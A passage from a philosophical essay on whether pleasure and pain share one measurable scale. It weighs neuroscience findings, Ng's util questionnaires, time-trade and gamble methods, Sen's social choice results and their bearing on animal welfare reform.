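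Shriver argues, against the Epicurean view, that pleasure and pain depend on different parts of the brain. He grants that one review listed sixteen regions that are active during both. But a region can be active during an experience without being necessary for it, so he relies on the effects of damaging or stimulating regions. Some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, say they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. When researchers stimulated this region in rats, the animals avoided places where nothing had hurt them. Pleasure has its own "hedonic hotspots", where stimulation strengthens pleasure reactions. Damage to one of them, the ventral pallidum, can leave a person unable to feel pleasure.

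In the broad sense of "pain", a sensation that no longer bothers someone isn't a pain, so the patients' reports suggest that unpleasantness can disappear while much of the sensation stays. Rachels discusses similar reports from people on painkillers and suspects that the sensation has changed too. His father found that the drug Demerol turned a sharp pain into something duller that didn't hurt.

A version of the Epicurean view might survive if pleasure and pain played directly opposing roles in our psychology, whatever parts of the brain they used. Shriver argues against this by citing *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a wide-ranging 2001 review of psychological research by Roy Baumeister and colleagues. The review reports that bad interactions between partners predict the success of a marriage far better than good ones do, that people spend longer thinking about bad events, and that pessimism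 predicts health better than optimism. These findings concern effects on marriages, attention and health, not how much pleasure or pain anyone felt, and an event can have large effects without feeling very intense.

Shriver cites a diary study by R. J. Larsen against Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. People recorded their feelings and the day's events for 56 days, and raters judged how good or bad each event would be for an average person. On days when the raters judged the good and bad events to be about equal, people reported more negative feeling than positive. This could mean that bad events hurt more than equally good ones please, or that the raters underestimated how bad the bad events were.

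James Griffin had already suggested a way to keep one scale despite such results. If three units of pleasure seem to balance only one unit of pain, perhaps we miscounted and there was only one unit of pleasure. Shriver answers that this needs evidence of some function that relates pleasure to pain. He is right that recalibrating is too easy without such evidence, but the greater strength of bad experiences doesn't show that no such function exists, because the function might just be steep.

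Shriver argues against Sidgwick's symmetry by comparing how pleasure and suffering relate to desire. In one experiment, former addicts preferred a solution containing a little morphine to plain saline, though they reported no extra pleasure from it. Rats on amphetamines pressed a lever frantically for sugar pellets without seeming to like them any more than before. Other rats, with damage to the motivational system, still made the facial expressions of pleasure when given sugar but no longer tried to get it. Evidently, pleasure and desire can each occur without the other. By contrast, Shriver claims that suffering always involves some desire for it to end. Damage to the anterior cingulate seems to remove both the unpleasantness of pain and the desire to avoid it.

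The claim about suffering has weaker support than the claim about pleasure. Two things that disappear together after one injury may not do so after another, and Shriver concedes that later results could undermine his view. The rat findings are also a bigger problem for response theories than for dimensionalism, which doesn't tie pleasure to desire. Even Heathwood could reply that wanting a pellet isn't the same as wanting, for its own sake, the taste already in one's mouth.

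Shriver does not deny that people can weigh pleasure against pain in their own lives. He notes that they put up with discomfort for later enjoyment and sometimes decide that a good night is worth the next day's hangover.

### What the scans can detect

More recent experiments have looked for a common scale by scanning people during both pleasure and pain. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave 58 volunteers liquid chocolate and capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn. Throughout, the volunteers continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Seven of 48 brain regions carried information about both the pleasure and the pain.

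Within those seven regions, Lee and colleagues trained one model to predict the signed rating, from very unpleasant to very pleasant, and another to predict its strength regardless of sign. Both did better than chance, including in a second group of 62 people, and they used largely different parts of the same regions. So there is a faint sign of a scale that runs from pain to pleasure. In the first group, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.25 for strength and only 0.11 for the signed scale, where 1 would be perfect. The team had also converted the ratings into ranks, because the burning was stronger than the pleasure. Ranks have no unit, so the models could not show how much chocolate balances how much burning.

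A model trained on good and bad experiences together may also succeed partly by telling the two classes apart. Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026), in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, used a stricter test on data from three people, who each spent about 18 hours in a scanner smelling 160 odours. They trained a model on pleasant smells alone and then had it predict ratings of unpleasant ones. There were three possible results:

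- If a brain area uses one signed scale, the model should carry on below zero and place a mild stench above a foul one.
- If the area registers only how strong the reaction is, the model should get the order backwards and rate the foulest smell as the most pleasant.
- If the area handles pleasant and unpleasant smells separately, the model should do no better than chance.

In the amygdala and the piriform cortex, an early smell-processing area, the model performed at chance. In the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, it got the order backwards, though only slightly. Sagar and colleagues found no signed scale in any area they examined, even though a more conventional analysis of the same data had seemed to find one in all of them. That should make us cautious about earlier reports of a single scale. But the study covered only three people and one sense, and a result at chance means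 only that the method found no shared code. Sagar and colleagues also point out that studies of decision-making have found overlapping codes for good and bad outcomes in this part of the brain. Perhaps the brain puts the two on one scale mainly when a person has to choose.

Other brain-scanning studies are just as divided. In *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* (2020), activity changed linearly from bad to good feelings in only one region, the superior parietal lobule. Other researchers have linked that region to number lines, so its activity might reflect the processing of quantities rather than the feeling itself. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* (2025) reports a brain pattern that predicted how emotionally aroused viewers were, even for new people and new films, but no such pattern for how good or bad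 they felt. Each viewer could still have their own scale running from negative to positive.

Pains may have more in common than introspection suggests. In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect* (2022), Čeko, Kragel and Woo exposed 55 people to painful heat, painful pressure, nasty images and nasty sounds. They found some brain patterns that tracked unpleasantness across all four and others specific to each. This fits a possibility that Rachels raised but did not rely on, that unpleasant experiences share a physical property even though they don't feel alike. The experiment used pleasant images only as a comparison, so it bears on what pains have in common, not on whether pleasure is their opposite.

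*Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations* (2025) describes an experiment on both pleasure and pain, in which sixty people received painful heat, salty water or sugar water. Cues that raised or lowered their expectations changed their ratings in similar ways in all three groups. But each person received only one of the three, so this similarity doesn't show that anyone experiences pleasure and pain on a single scale.

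Shriver's contrast between one system and two is too simple, because the brain's circuits seem to include both arrangements. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (2025) describes some areas where very different stimuli converge on a common code for good and bad, and others with "labeled lines" that connect particular stimuli to particular responses. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* (2026) likewise describes the circuits for reward and punishment as partially overlapping.

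Few of these experiments could have detected mixed feelings. Volunteers in Lee's and Sagar's studies rated each experience on a single scale from bad to good, so someone who both enjoyed and disliked a smell could only mark a compromise, perhaps the same neutral point as someone who felt nothing. Separate ratings for good and bad would distinguish these two people, but someone who reported both feelings might still be switching quickly between them rather than feeling both at once. Sagar and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which people's pleasure and displeasure at things they saw did not fall along a single axis.

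### From a scale of feeling to a scale of value

Even if the evidence eventually favours Shriver completely, people may still be able to weigh pleasure against pain. Suppose Nadia loves singing in public but gets terrible stage fright, and a scan shows that her joy and her fear arise in entirely separate circuits. She can still ask whether last night's concert was worth it, and she may have a good answer. Separate circuits could raise and lower one quantity, just as a radiator and an air conditioner with no parts in common can raise and lower one temperature. Even if her joy and fear share no dimension of feeling, she can compare how much each matters to her, as people compare a higher salary with a longer commute.

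Now suppose Moen is right instead, and a perfect meter measures both feelings on one dimension. For the whole concert, it shows 6 units of joy and 4 of fear. Nadia's brother counts them equally and gets 6 − 4 = 2, so he thinks the concert was good for her on balance. Her teacher accepts both readings but thinks suffering deserves twice the weight, and gets 6 − 8 = −2. They agree on the amounts of pleasure and pain but still disagree about how much pain should count against pleasure.

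Nadia's brother might insist that the meter is built so that equal distances from zero always matter equally. The teacher would then say that the meter should have shown 8 units of fear. To calibrate it that way, someone would already have to know how much joy makes up for a given amount of fear.

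## How can one person's pleasures be measured against that person's pains?

Harnad grants that each of us can weigh our own pleasures against our own pains, and few people would disagree. Nadia can tell us whether the concert was worth the stage fright. If she says it was, we know that her joy made up for her fear, but not how much more fear she would have put up with. We need that amount to calculate the classical sum.

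Sidgwick thought we take such numbers for granted whenever we plan ahead. In ordinary prudent reasoning, he wrote, we implicitly assume that all the pleasures and pains a human being can feel "bear a finite ratio to each other". A root canal might outweigh the pleasure of a biscuit three thousand times over, but not infinitely. (Some philosophers make an exception for the very worst suffering.)

Sidgwick defended this assumption only modestly. In a passage that Klocksiem quotes, he admitted that we usually have to compare feelings in imagination. At best, this tells us that if we could feel two things together, exactly as we felt them apart, we would find one more desirable than the other "in some definite ratio". He conceded that experience cannot confirm this, and said only that reflection irresistibly suggests it and experience does not contradict it. But experience doesn't obviously contradict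 the weaker assumption that our feelings have a rough order without ratios, so anyone who wants the ratios has to explain how we could find them.

### Counting noticeable steps

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that continually records how intense a person's pleasure is. When its readings are plotted over time, the area between the curve and the zero line is the quantity of happiness in that period. Edgeworth's unit of pleasure was the smallest increase a person can notice.

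Ng (1996), in *Happiness Surveys*, turned this idea into a questionnaire. His unit, the util, is a just perceivable rise in well-being that lasts for a just perceivable time. Suppose you drink a cup of coffee in 50 seconds and find it mildly enjoyable. If halving the enjoyment would leave it barely detectable, its intensity is two steps. If you need half a second to notice any enjoyment, the coffee lasts for 100 such intervals, and you get 2 × 100 = 200 utils from it.

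A step counts only if it changes how good you feel. Ng can distinguish many shades of paint on his fence, but he gets no utils from the difference if he doesn't care which shade it is. He also leaves out later effects, such as what the coffee does to your health.

In 1993 Ng gave the questionnaire to 41 graduate students in Beijing, after about an hour of explanation. They first estimated the utils in one serving of something they moderately liked to eat or drink. The average was 413, with a standard deviation of 514. Some of this variation doesn't count against the method, because the students chose different foods and drinks. They then used the serving as a unit to measure their lives, and estimated that an average week contained about 653 servings' worth of happiness and 398 of unhappiness.

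Ng reports that most students gave mutually consistent answers, but some of the averages are hard to reconcile. The students attributed about 21,000 utils of unhappiness a week to physical illness and injury. When Ng asked how much happier they would be with a fifth less illness and pain, the average answer was about 48,000 utils a week, more than twice what they had attributed to illness and injury. A gap this large makes it doubtful that the students were counting anything, even though a few huge answers may have pulled up the average and illness can also reduce pleasure without adding pain.

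Even with better answers, the method would still treat all noticeable steps as equal in size, but noticing a difference only shows that we can tell two feelings apart. Someone might detect tiny changes in a mild itch but struggle to distinguish two levels of agony, even though the gap between the agonies matters far more. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that people are capable of vast variation in pleasure and pain. If so, a step near either extreme could be many times larger than a step near the middle.

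*A Happy Probability* defends a similar assumption about survey scores. It argues that treating them as cardinal is reasonable for now because dropping the assumption would change few practical conclusions, and that researchers could in theory correct statistically for departures from it. That may be good enough for comparing average job satisfaction, but it is less reassuring for working out how much pleasure would make up for an hour of torture.

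Even if all steps of pleasure were equal to each other, and all steps of pain were equal to each other, we could not learn from counting them how much pleasure it takes to offset one step of pain. Nadia's brother and her teacher could both count six steps of joy and four of fear at the concert. Her brother, who weighs joy and fear equally, would conclude that the concert was good for her on balance, while her teacher, who gives suffering double weight, would conclude that it was bad.

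Ng could answer that his unit is a step in overall well-being, and that such a step is the same whether it takes someone from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. But that is the point in dispute. One of his students objected that happiness and suffering are "two separate things, not summable". We could test Ng's claim by raising Nadia's joy and her fear by one noticeable step each and asking whether she is better off, worse off or neither. If she says neither, one step of joy offsets one step of fear, at least at that point on the scale. But she has to weigh joy against fear directly to answer, and counting steps doesn't help her do that.

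### Lengthening the pleasure

Another method compares durations. A hygienist is going to scrape Omar's teeth for ten minutes, and we ask him how long a foot massage would have to last to just make up for it. He says thirty minutes. A minute of scraping is therefore as bad for him as three minutes of massage are good, so if we score the massage at 1 per minute, the scraping scores −3. If ten minutes of his favourite music would also make up for the scraping, the music scores 3.

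Klocksiem traces this idea through several philosophers. Hastings Rashdall argued that if you don't mind whether you get one minute of one pleasure or two minutes of another, you regard the first as twice as pleasant. James Griffin applied the idea to leisure. Someone who would give up five hours of leisure to campaign for saving a chestnut tree, and ten for saving a stone wall, values the wall about twice as much as the tree. The method is attractive because it uses units of time, and people only have to judge when they value two things equally.

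The method assumes that every minute at a given intensity counts the same. An obvious objection is that a six-hour baseball game isn't twice as much fun as a three-hour one. Klocksiem replies that even devoted fans get tired of the game, so the intensity drops. He seems right, and we can require constant intensity without assuming a unit in advance, because Omar only has to judge that the massage feels as good in its twentieth minute as in its first.

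People who care about the order in which things happen pose a harder problem. One of Ng's students said that if happiness and unhappiness cancelled out over a period, but things had been getting better throughout, they would usually count the period as a happy one. Ng attributes this to faulty memory, a kind of short-sightedness about the past. If it is instead a reasonable view about what makes a period go well, the value of a minute depends on what comes before and after it, and the area under Edgeworth's curve does not capture that.

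People may also have no precise answer to give. Klocksiem describes watching the Red Sox pitcher Jon Lester complete a no-hitter, a rare game in which the opposing team gets no hits. The final out gave him much more intense pleasure than a diving catch earlier in the game. He is sure only that the pleasure of the catch would have to last quite a bit longer to equal the pleasure of the final out. He points out that a balance with friction in its pivot is also imprecise, yet nobody concludes that objects have no mass. But we know how to build a better balance, and it is less clear how we could get a better answer about the catch.

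Unlike counting steps, the clock method compares pleasure with pain. But Omar's −3 combines how much the scraping hurts with how much that hurt counts. Nadia's brother and her teacher can both accept that thirty minutes of massage make up for ten of scraping, yet disagree about how much pain the scraping contains. Her brother would say three units a minute. Her teacher, who counts each unit of pain double, would say one and a half.

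We could try to separate the two by combining the methods. If the massage is one noticeable step above neutral and the scraping is two steps below, then thirty minutes at one step balance ten minutes at two, so each step of pain counts as much as one and a half steps of pleasure. This exchange rate depends on the assumption that noticeable steps are equal.

### Choosing between gambles

Some experiences can't be stretched out, and nobody should have to undergo an hour of severe pain to help us measure it. Gambles avoid both difficulties. Suppose Omar can have a quiet, neutral evening for certain, or take a gamble that gives him either a wonderful concert or a night of toothache. He finds the gamble exactly as good as the quiet evening when the chance of the concert is 80 per cent. If the quiet evening is 0, the concert is worth G and the toothache costs B, then

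$$0 = 0.8G - 0.2B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = 4G$$

The toothache counts four times as much as the concert.

Ng uses gambles to measure misfortunes against small pleasures. Suppose you get 20 more utils from one ice cream than from another, and the highest risk of some misfortune you would accept to have the better one is 1 per cent. Having the misfortune instead of the better ice cream must then leave you 20 ÷ 0.01 = 2,000 utils worse off.

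These calculations assume that people weigh each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest expected value, and that some risk of the bad outcome is small enough to accept. People often don't weigh probabilities this way, especially when their feelings are involved. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) compared money lotteries with emotionally charged medical decisions. In the medical decisions, the weight people gave to an outcome departed further from its real probability. If Omar reacts to a 20 per cent risk of toothache as though it were 35 per cent, his choice shows that 0.65G = 0.35B, so the toothache is less than twice as bad as the concert is good.

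Ng thinks most apparent failures to maximise expected value disappear once we include regret and the thrill of gambling among the outcomes, and that the rest are mistakes. He may be right, but then we can't infer values from choices until we know how much regret, thrill and error affected them. Even if two people enjoy the concert equally and suffer equally from the toothache, one might demand better odds because he dislikes risk, and the formula would then wrongly imply that his toothache hurts more. Ng himself warns against confusing utility as a record of preferences with utility as satisfaction, and gambles seem to measure preferences.

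### Is it nonsense to subtract pain from pleasure?

Some critics say that even if one of these methods gave us numbers, adding or subtracting them would be meaningless. Klocksiem, in his dissertation and in *The Amenability of Pleasure and Pain to Aggregation* (2010), replies to several such arguments, most of which he takes from the philosopher John Hall.

One argument against adding pleasures together compares pleasure to temperature. Mixing a bowl of water at 50 degrees with another at 60 doesn't produce water at 110. Klocksiem answers that temperature is a kind of average, heat spread over a volume, and that the heat in the two bowls does add up. On this view, the amount of pleasure in an experience is its intensity multiplied by its duration, and these amounts add up as heat does. Two ten-minute massages at intensity 1 never reach intensity 2, but together they contain 20 units of pleasure.

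Another argument against summing compares pleasure and pain to distances in opposite directions. If a door is five feet in front of you and a filing cabinet is three feet behind, there is no combined door-and-cabinet two feet away. Likewise, if you enjoy your coffee at intensity 5 and mind the dreary weather at intensity 3, there is no single thing you enjoy at intensity 2. Klocksiem agrees, but says the sum doesn't require such a thing. It measures how much you are enjoying yourself overall, and both the coffee and the weather contribute to that.

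Pain can be subtracted from pleasure without destroying any pleasure. If you enjoy coffee at intensity 1 for five minutes, you get 5 units of pleasure. Seven minutes give you 7 units, but if you also burn your tongue and feel pain at intensity 2 for one of those minutes, the net total is 5. The longer coffee break has more gross pleasure but the same net pleasure. This example illustrates the subtraction, but it assumes that one unit of pain offsets one unit of pleasure.

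Klocksiem has more trouble answering an argument about toothaches. According to that argument, we can say that five aching teeth hurt more than two, but it makes no sense to ask whether curing one tooth brings more relief to a man with two aching teeth or a man with five. In Klocksiem's version, a dentist takes Adam from two aching teeth to one and Burt from five to one. Burt started in more pain than Adam and ended in the same pain, so Burt must have had more relief.

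That is correct, but Klocksiem has changed the case. Burt's improvement includes all of Adam's and more, so we can tell that it is larger just by ranking their pains. In the original case, one man goes from two aching teeth to one and the other from five to four, and we can't tell from a ranking which drop is bigger. The same problem arises when we compare one patient's improvements on two visits, so it isn't limited to comparisons between people.

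Klocksiem also argues that feelings have real intervals because they form a continuum, unlike places in a batting order. But a continuum can have an order without a fixed measure of distance. Squaring every number on a continuous scale that starts at zero preserves the order and leaves no gaps, but 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 4 and 9, so the steps between them are no longer equal.

Ng has a better argument for intervals. If someone is happier in situation A than in B, and happier in B than in C, we can ask which difference is greater. If people's feelings could only be ranked, they would have to dismiss this question as meaningless, and they don't. Omar can surely say that going from an agonising abscess to a dull ache was a bigger relief than going from a dull ache to nothing. Such judgements can be very rough. Ng is certain only that his happiness in 1995 was between two and six times his happiness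 in 1967. Many sums would come out differently at the two ends of that range, but even a rough amount gives more information than a ranking.

### What animals and people will trade

If people find it hard to report their exchange rates, perhaps we can infer them from their behavior. When Ng's mouse crosses the electrified strip, this shows only that the brain stimulation attracted it more than the shocks deterred it at those strengths. To find a rate, an experimenter would have to increase the shocks until the mouse refused to cross, then repeat the test with weaker and stronger stimulation. Even then, the rate might not reflect pleasure, since animals can want something more without enjoying it more, as the rats on amphetamines seemed to do.

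Hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells, make trade-offs too. For *Motivational trade-offs and potential pain experience in hermit crabs* (2009), Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave crabs electric shocks of increasing strength inside their shells. Crabs in a less preferred type of shell moved out at weaker shocks than crabs in a preferred type. A fixed reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seem to combine the shock and the shell's quality in some way. But a shell is shelter, and a crab could value it without getting any pleasure from it.

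In *How Humans Integrate the Prospects of Pain and Reward during Choice*, Talmi, Dayan and colleagues (2009) studied how people combine money and pain when making decisions. In each round, volunteers chose between two faces on a screen. One face gave them a 75 per cent chance of an outcome, and the other gave them a 25 per cent chance of the same outcome. Each outcome combined a sum of money, ranging from a loss of 57 pence to a gain of 57 pence, with either a light touch or a painful electric shock. So when the outcome was a gain and a shock, the face with the better chance of money also had the higher risk of pain.

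In the simplest model, the shock takes a fixed amount off the value of the money. If that amount is 15 pence, offers of 20 and 50 pence are worth 5 and 35. Talmi and colleagues compared this additive model with an interactive one, in which the prospect of pain also makes people less sensitive to money. Suppose the shock reduces the value of any money by a fifth and then takes off 15 pence. The same offers are then worth 16 − 15 = 1 and 40 − 15 = 25, so the shock lowers the value of the smaller offer by 19 pence and the larger by 25.

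The interactive model best fitted the choices of the 18 people in the analysis. On a score that penalises complexity, where lower is better, it got 3,841, against 3,851 for the additive model and 4,128 for a model that ignored pain. Including pain therefore improved the fit much more than letting it interact with money did. Eleven people became less sensitive to money when they faced a shock, while the other seven behaved as if the shock were equivalent to losing a fixed amount of money.

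For those eleven, a shock offset more pence when more money was on offer, so there was no single exchange rate between shocks and pence. If pleasure and pain work in the same way, the formula P − λN is too simple even for one person, because it gives each unit of pain the same weight however much pleasure comes with it. A defender of the formula can reply that money is not pleasure. The thought of a shock might make us less interested in 50 pence now without affecting how much we enjoy spending it later.

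Ng also suggests using money to compare experiences. If you would pay up to £30 to avoid one pain and £10 to avoid another, the first is three times as bad, provided that each pound matters equally to you. Ivo Vlaev and colleagues (2009) cast doubt on this method in *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*. They had people bid in an auction for relief from painful shocks. The price people would pay to avoid a given pain depended heavily on which other pains they had recently felt and how much cash they had in hand. Later brain-scanning work suggests that both the absolute badness of a pain and its rank among other pains influence what people will pay.

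These prices could shift even if the amount of pain stayed the same. People with more cash to spend may pay more because each penny matters less to them, although the shock hurts just as much. The influence of recent pains is harder to interpret, because we can't tell from the bids alone whether the same shock feels worse after mild ones than after severe ones, or whether it feels the same and people judge its price by comparison.

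People may also accept pain for reasons other than pleasure. In the experiment described in *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted pain to get information that was of no practical use to them. They may have enjoyed learning it, but *When knowledge hurts* also considers the possibility that they accepted the pain to relieve the unpleasantness of uncertainty. In that case, their choices would show how they weigh pain against another unpleasant state rather than against pleasure.

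According to *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, most neuroeconomists, who study the brain processes behind choices, think that animals and people use a single value to represent a prospect that contains both good and bad. The paper notes that Vlaev and others have criticised this view. The trade-offs do show that mice, crabs and people can rank such prospects. If the rankings are consistent, we can always find numbers to match them, but those numbers need not be values that existed before the choice. A shopper may enter a carpet market with no price in mind, haggle for an hour and pay £200, but that doesn't mean the carpet was worth exactly £200 to her all along.

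### Asking before, during and after

For ethical reasons, Talmi and colleagues used only shocks that their volunteers could tolerate without distress. These shocks affected people's choices only when the sums they could win were fairly small. Experiments like this can show which discomforts people accept for small amounts of money, but Harnad's argument is about agony.

With severe pain, the answer may also depend on when we ask. Suppose Omar agrees to an hour of it in return for a month's holiday. Ten minutes in, he begs to stop and would give up the holiday and his savings too. Six weeks later, after the holiday, he says he would do it again. During the pain, he would give up far more to avoid it than he would before or after.

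Pain may weaken self-control, which is one reason to discount what Omar says while he is in pain. *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* describes pain as a possible "hot" state, like craving a drug. When heroin addicts are craving, they become more eager for immediate rewards of both heroin and money. If pain has a similar effect, Omar's plea may exaggerate how bad the pain is compared with the holiday, because relief is available now and the holiday is weeks away.

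But Omar's calmer judgements are also suspect, since he makes them when he isn't in pain. Ng admits that he can't remember whether he was happier in 1986 or 1987. People may be no better at remembering how an hour of agony felt. During the pain, Omar knows exactly how bad it is but has to imagine the holiday.

Sidgwick's test for comparing a pleasure with a pain was to imagine feeling both at once, each just as it felt on its own. We can come close to this with mild feelings, as in Moen's test with chocolate and a pinched finger. But nobody could enjoy a beach in the usual way while in agony, so the test is least useful for severe pains, which matter most.

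Harnad's own example has the same difficulty. He doubts that any two people would agree on how much pain a given pleasure is worth, but his own judgment may also change. He might decide beforehand that an orgasm is worth ten lashes, then change his mind after three.

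## Can one person's pleasure be weighed against another's pain?

Even if Harnad could settle how many lashes he would take for an orgasm, he would still deny that anyone can weigh his orgasms against another person's agony. He might mean that nobody can compare his pleasure with the other person's pain, or that the comparison would justify nothing even if we could make it, because the person in agony gets none of the pleasure.

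A person can believe either of these without the other. Someone could hold that we cannot compare one person's pleasure with another's pain, yet think that a large enough pleasure would justify the pain if we could measure both. Someone else could think that we compare other people's feelings quite well, but that no amount of enjoyment justifies hurting a person who gets nothing in return.

### Two children and two scales

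Maya and Felix's father is driving them and has to choose between a winding mountain road and the motorway. Maya loves hairpin bends and would get 6 units of pleasure from the mountain road. Felix gets carsick and would feel 4 units of pain. On the motorway, neither would feel pleasure or pain. If their units are equal, the mountain road scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the motorway scores 0. But if one of Felix's units is worth three of Maya's, the mountain road scores 6 − 12 = −6, and their father should take the motorway.

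Felix can't tell his father which scale is right by describing his own feelings more carefully. If he says being carsick is twice as bad as stubbing his toe, the two pains are 4 and 2 on his scale and 12 and 6 on Maya's. He would also make the same trade-offs between his own pleasures and pains on either scale.

The economist Lionel Robbins thought this problem had no solution. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) quotes a 1938 passage in which he wrote that every mind is inscrutable to every other and that "no common denominator of feelings is possible". The second claim is stronger, because it implies that there is no fact about whether Felix's nausea is greater than Maya's delight, whereas the first implies only that their father can't find out.

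Klocksiem describes several attempts to compare feelings by watching what people do. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a friend who visits twice after playing tennis. He drinks tepid water on one visit and three times as much cold soft drink on the other, and he smiles only at the soft drink. Brandt infers that he enjoyed the soft drink much more. Klocksiem objects that how much a guest drinks also depends on his thirst and his manners. For example, he may hold back from a drink he likes because he knows it is expensive. Klocksiem adds that Brandt has compared only two experiences of the same person. Ilmar Waldner suggested that, other things being equal, people who choose quickly and firmly have stronger preferences than people who struggle to decide. Klocksiem replies that we never know whether other things are equal.

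He himself accepts that we can't make reliable comparisons, but denies that this casts doubt on the quantities themselves. The number of fish in the Atlantic at noon on a particular day in 1700 was definite, although nobody could have counted them. Likewise, Felix's nausea might be greater than Maya's delight even if nobody can ever establish it. This is a good answer to the positivist Otto Neurath, who thought that claims about which situation contains more happiness are often neither true nor false. But it shows only that our ignorance is compatible with a common quantity, and we still need some reason to believe that there is one.

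Extreme cases give a reason to think that different people's feelings can be compared. Sen says that we have no great difficulty accepting that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. If Robbins were right that feelings have no common denominator, this comparison would be as meaningless as any other. Sen also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own.

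Sen calls this partial comparability, and it may be all the children's father needs. The mountain road scores 6 − 4k, where k is the number of Maya's units that equal one of Felix's, so he should take the motorway if k is above 1.5. If Felix is usually sick three times on the mountain road and Maya merely likes the view, their father may be confident that k is between 2 and 10, which is enough to choose the motorway. If he can only narrow k to between 0.5 and 3, he can't tell which road is better.

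Some scepticism about comparisons concerns preferences rather than feelings. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman that, if all we have is each person's ranking of the options, we can compare people only when they are at the top or bottom of their own rankings. This is a serious problem for anyone who equates welfare with getting what one wants. It is less serious for hedonists, who want to know how bad Felix feels and can use his facial expression as evidence, as well as his ranking of the roads.

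### What Sen's framework requires

Social choice theory studies how to rank outcomes for a group based on how its members fare. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method using only the members' own rankings can meet a few mild conditions unless one person dictates the result. Amartya Sen proved that the same problem remains when the rankings are replaced with cardinal measurements, which also show how much better one option is than another, if each person's scale can't be compared with anyone else's.

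Sen's method is to ask which changes to the numbers would leave their information intact, and then to require that the ranking of outcomes survive those changes. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, set this out formally. If person i's welfare $u_i$ is cardinal but not comparable with anyone else's, we can replace it with

$$a_i u_i + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

and choose a different a and b for each person. The sum fails this test, because setting a at 3 for Felix and 1 for Maya reverses the ranking of the two roads.

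The sum passes only if everyone has the same a. The b's can differ as long as the outcomes contain the same people, because each b then adds the same amount to every total. So to rank the roads by their sums, the father must be able to compare Maya's gain from the mountain road with Felix's loss, but he doesn't need to know which child is happier to begin with.

Cardinal measurements on private scales are no more useful than rankings. When we compare two outcomes, each person has only two numbers, and we can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order by stretching and shifting that person's scale, so only their order is meaningful.

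We can use this to show that no rule for combining private scales, by addition or otherwise, can be impartial and still favour what is better for everyone. We write (2, 1) for an outcome in which Maya's welfare is 2 and Felix's is 1. An impartial rule must treat (2, 1) and (1, 2) as equally good, because they differ only in which child gets which amount. If we stretch Maya's scale so that her 2 becomes 4 and her 1 stays the same, the rule must also treat (4, 1) and (1, 2) as equally good. If we instead change Maya's 2 to 3 and Felix's 1 to 0, leaving the other two numbers alone, it must treat (3, 0) and (1, 2) as equally good. The rule must therefore treat (4, 1) and (3, 0) as equally good, although both children are better off in (4, 1).

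Someone who rejects all comparisons could object that impartiality already compares Maya's welfare with Felix's, because it treats her 2 and his 2 as interchangeable. But giving up impartiality has an unattractive consequence. Blackorby and Bossert present a theorem about rules that rank every outcome, prefer whatever is better for everyone, and don't change their ranking abruptly when welfare changes slightly. If private rescaling never changes such a rule's ranking, the rule must follow one person's welfare and ignore everyone else's. The father would always have to choose the road that suits Maya, or always the road that suits Felix.

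Even modest comparisons between people are enough to avoid this result. If we can tell who is worse off, though not by how much, we can rank outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. If we can compare both levels and differences, we can also use the utilitarian sum. And if people's scales share a true zero, we can give extra weight to welfare below it while still counting pleasure, for instance by counting negative welfare double. Felix's −4 would then count as −8, and the mountain road would lose by 2.

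### Ng's case for comparing

Ng points out that if we refuse to compare one individual's gains with another's losses, we are likely to be stuck with the status quo. Almost no reform is what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Even Ng's own mild proposals don't meet that standard, because larger cages cost farmers money and a ban on cutting live eels is a nuisance for fishmongers. Ng also imagines a meat eater asking what right we have to inflict on him the pain of eating less meat, just to make chickens more comfortable. Unless we can compare what the animals gain with what these people lose, we can't say that the reforms make things better on the whole.

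Pivato (2009) describes the general version of this problem in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. In models that allow no comparisons of well-being between individuals, all outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing count as equally desirable. A country full of battery cages and a country with none could therefore rank equally.

This shows that refusing to compare has serious drawbacks, but not that comparisons are possible. Refusing also gives us no more reason to keep the cages as they are than to enlarge them, so it favours the status quo only if reformers have to prove that a change is an improvement and their opponents don't have to prove anything.

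Harnad could also answer that the meat eater's lost pleasure doesn't count. But Harnad can't dismiss every harm that reform does to people, because a farmer who goes bankrupt suffers. And he would need to compare the pain of different individuals even if reform affected no humans. Ng asks us to choose between giving all caged chickens somewhat larger cages and keeping half in their current cages while the other half range freely. To find out which option leaves less pain, we have to compare how much pain a slightly larger cage spares one hen with how much ranging freely spares another.

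In practice, Harnad does judge the feelings of other species, writing of the "unspeakable agony" that humans inflict on them (Harnad, 2018). Calling a pig's suffering agony means judging its intensity by a standard that applies to more than one animal. A rough standard may be enough, as with Nero. Ng thinks that if people gave animal welfare even one per cent of the importance of human welfare, they would have banned cutting live eels in half long ago.

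Ng also argues that comparisons are possible in principle, because he thinks they could be impossible only if souls existed. If feelings depend entirely on the brain, two people in the same brain state must feel the same, so at least one comparison has a definite answer. But Maya and Felix have different brains. Materialism implies that if his nausea is greater than her delight, something physical makes it so, but it doesn't imply that every such question has an answer. Similarly, novels consist entirely of words, but that doesn't give us a unit for comparing their suspense.

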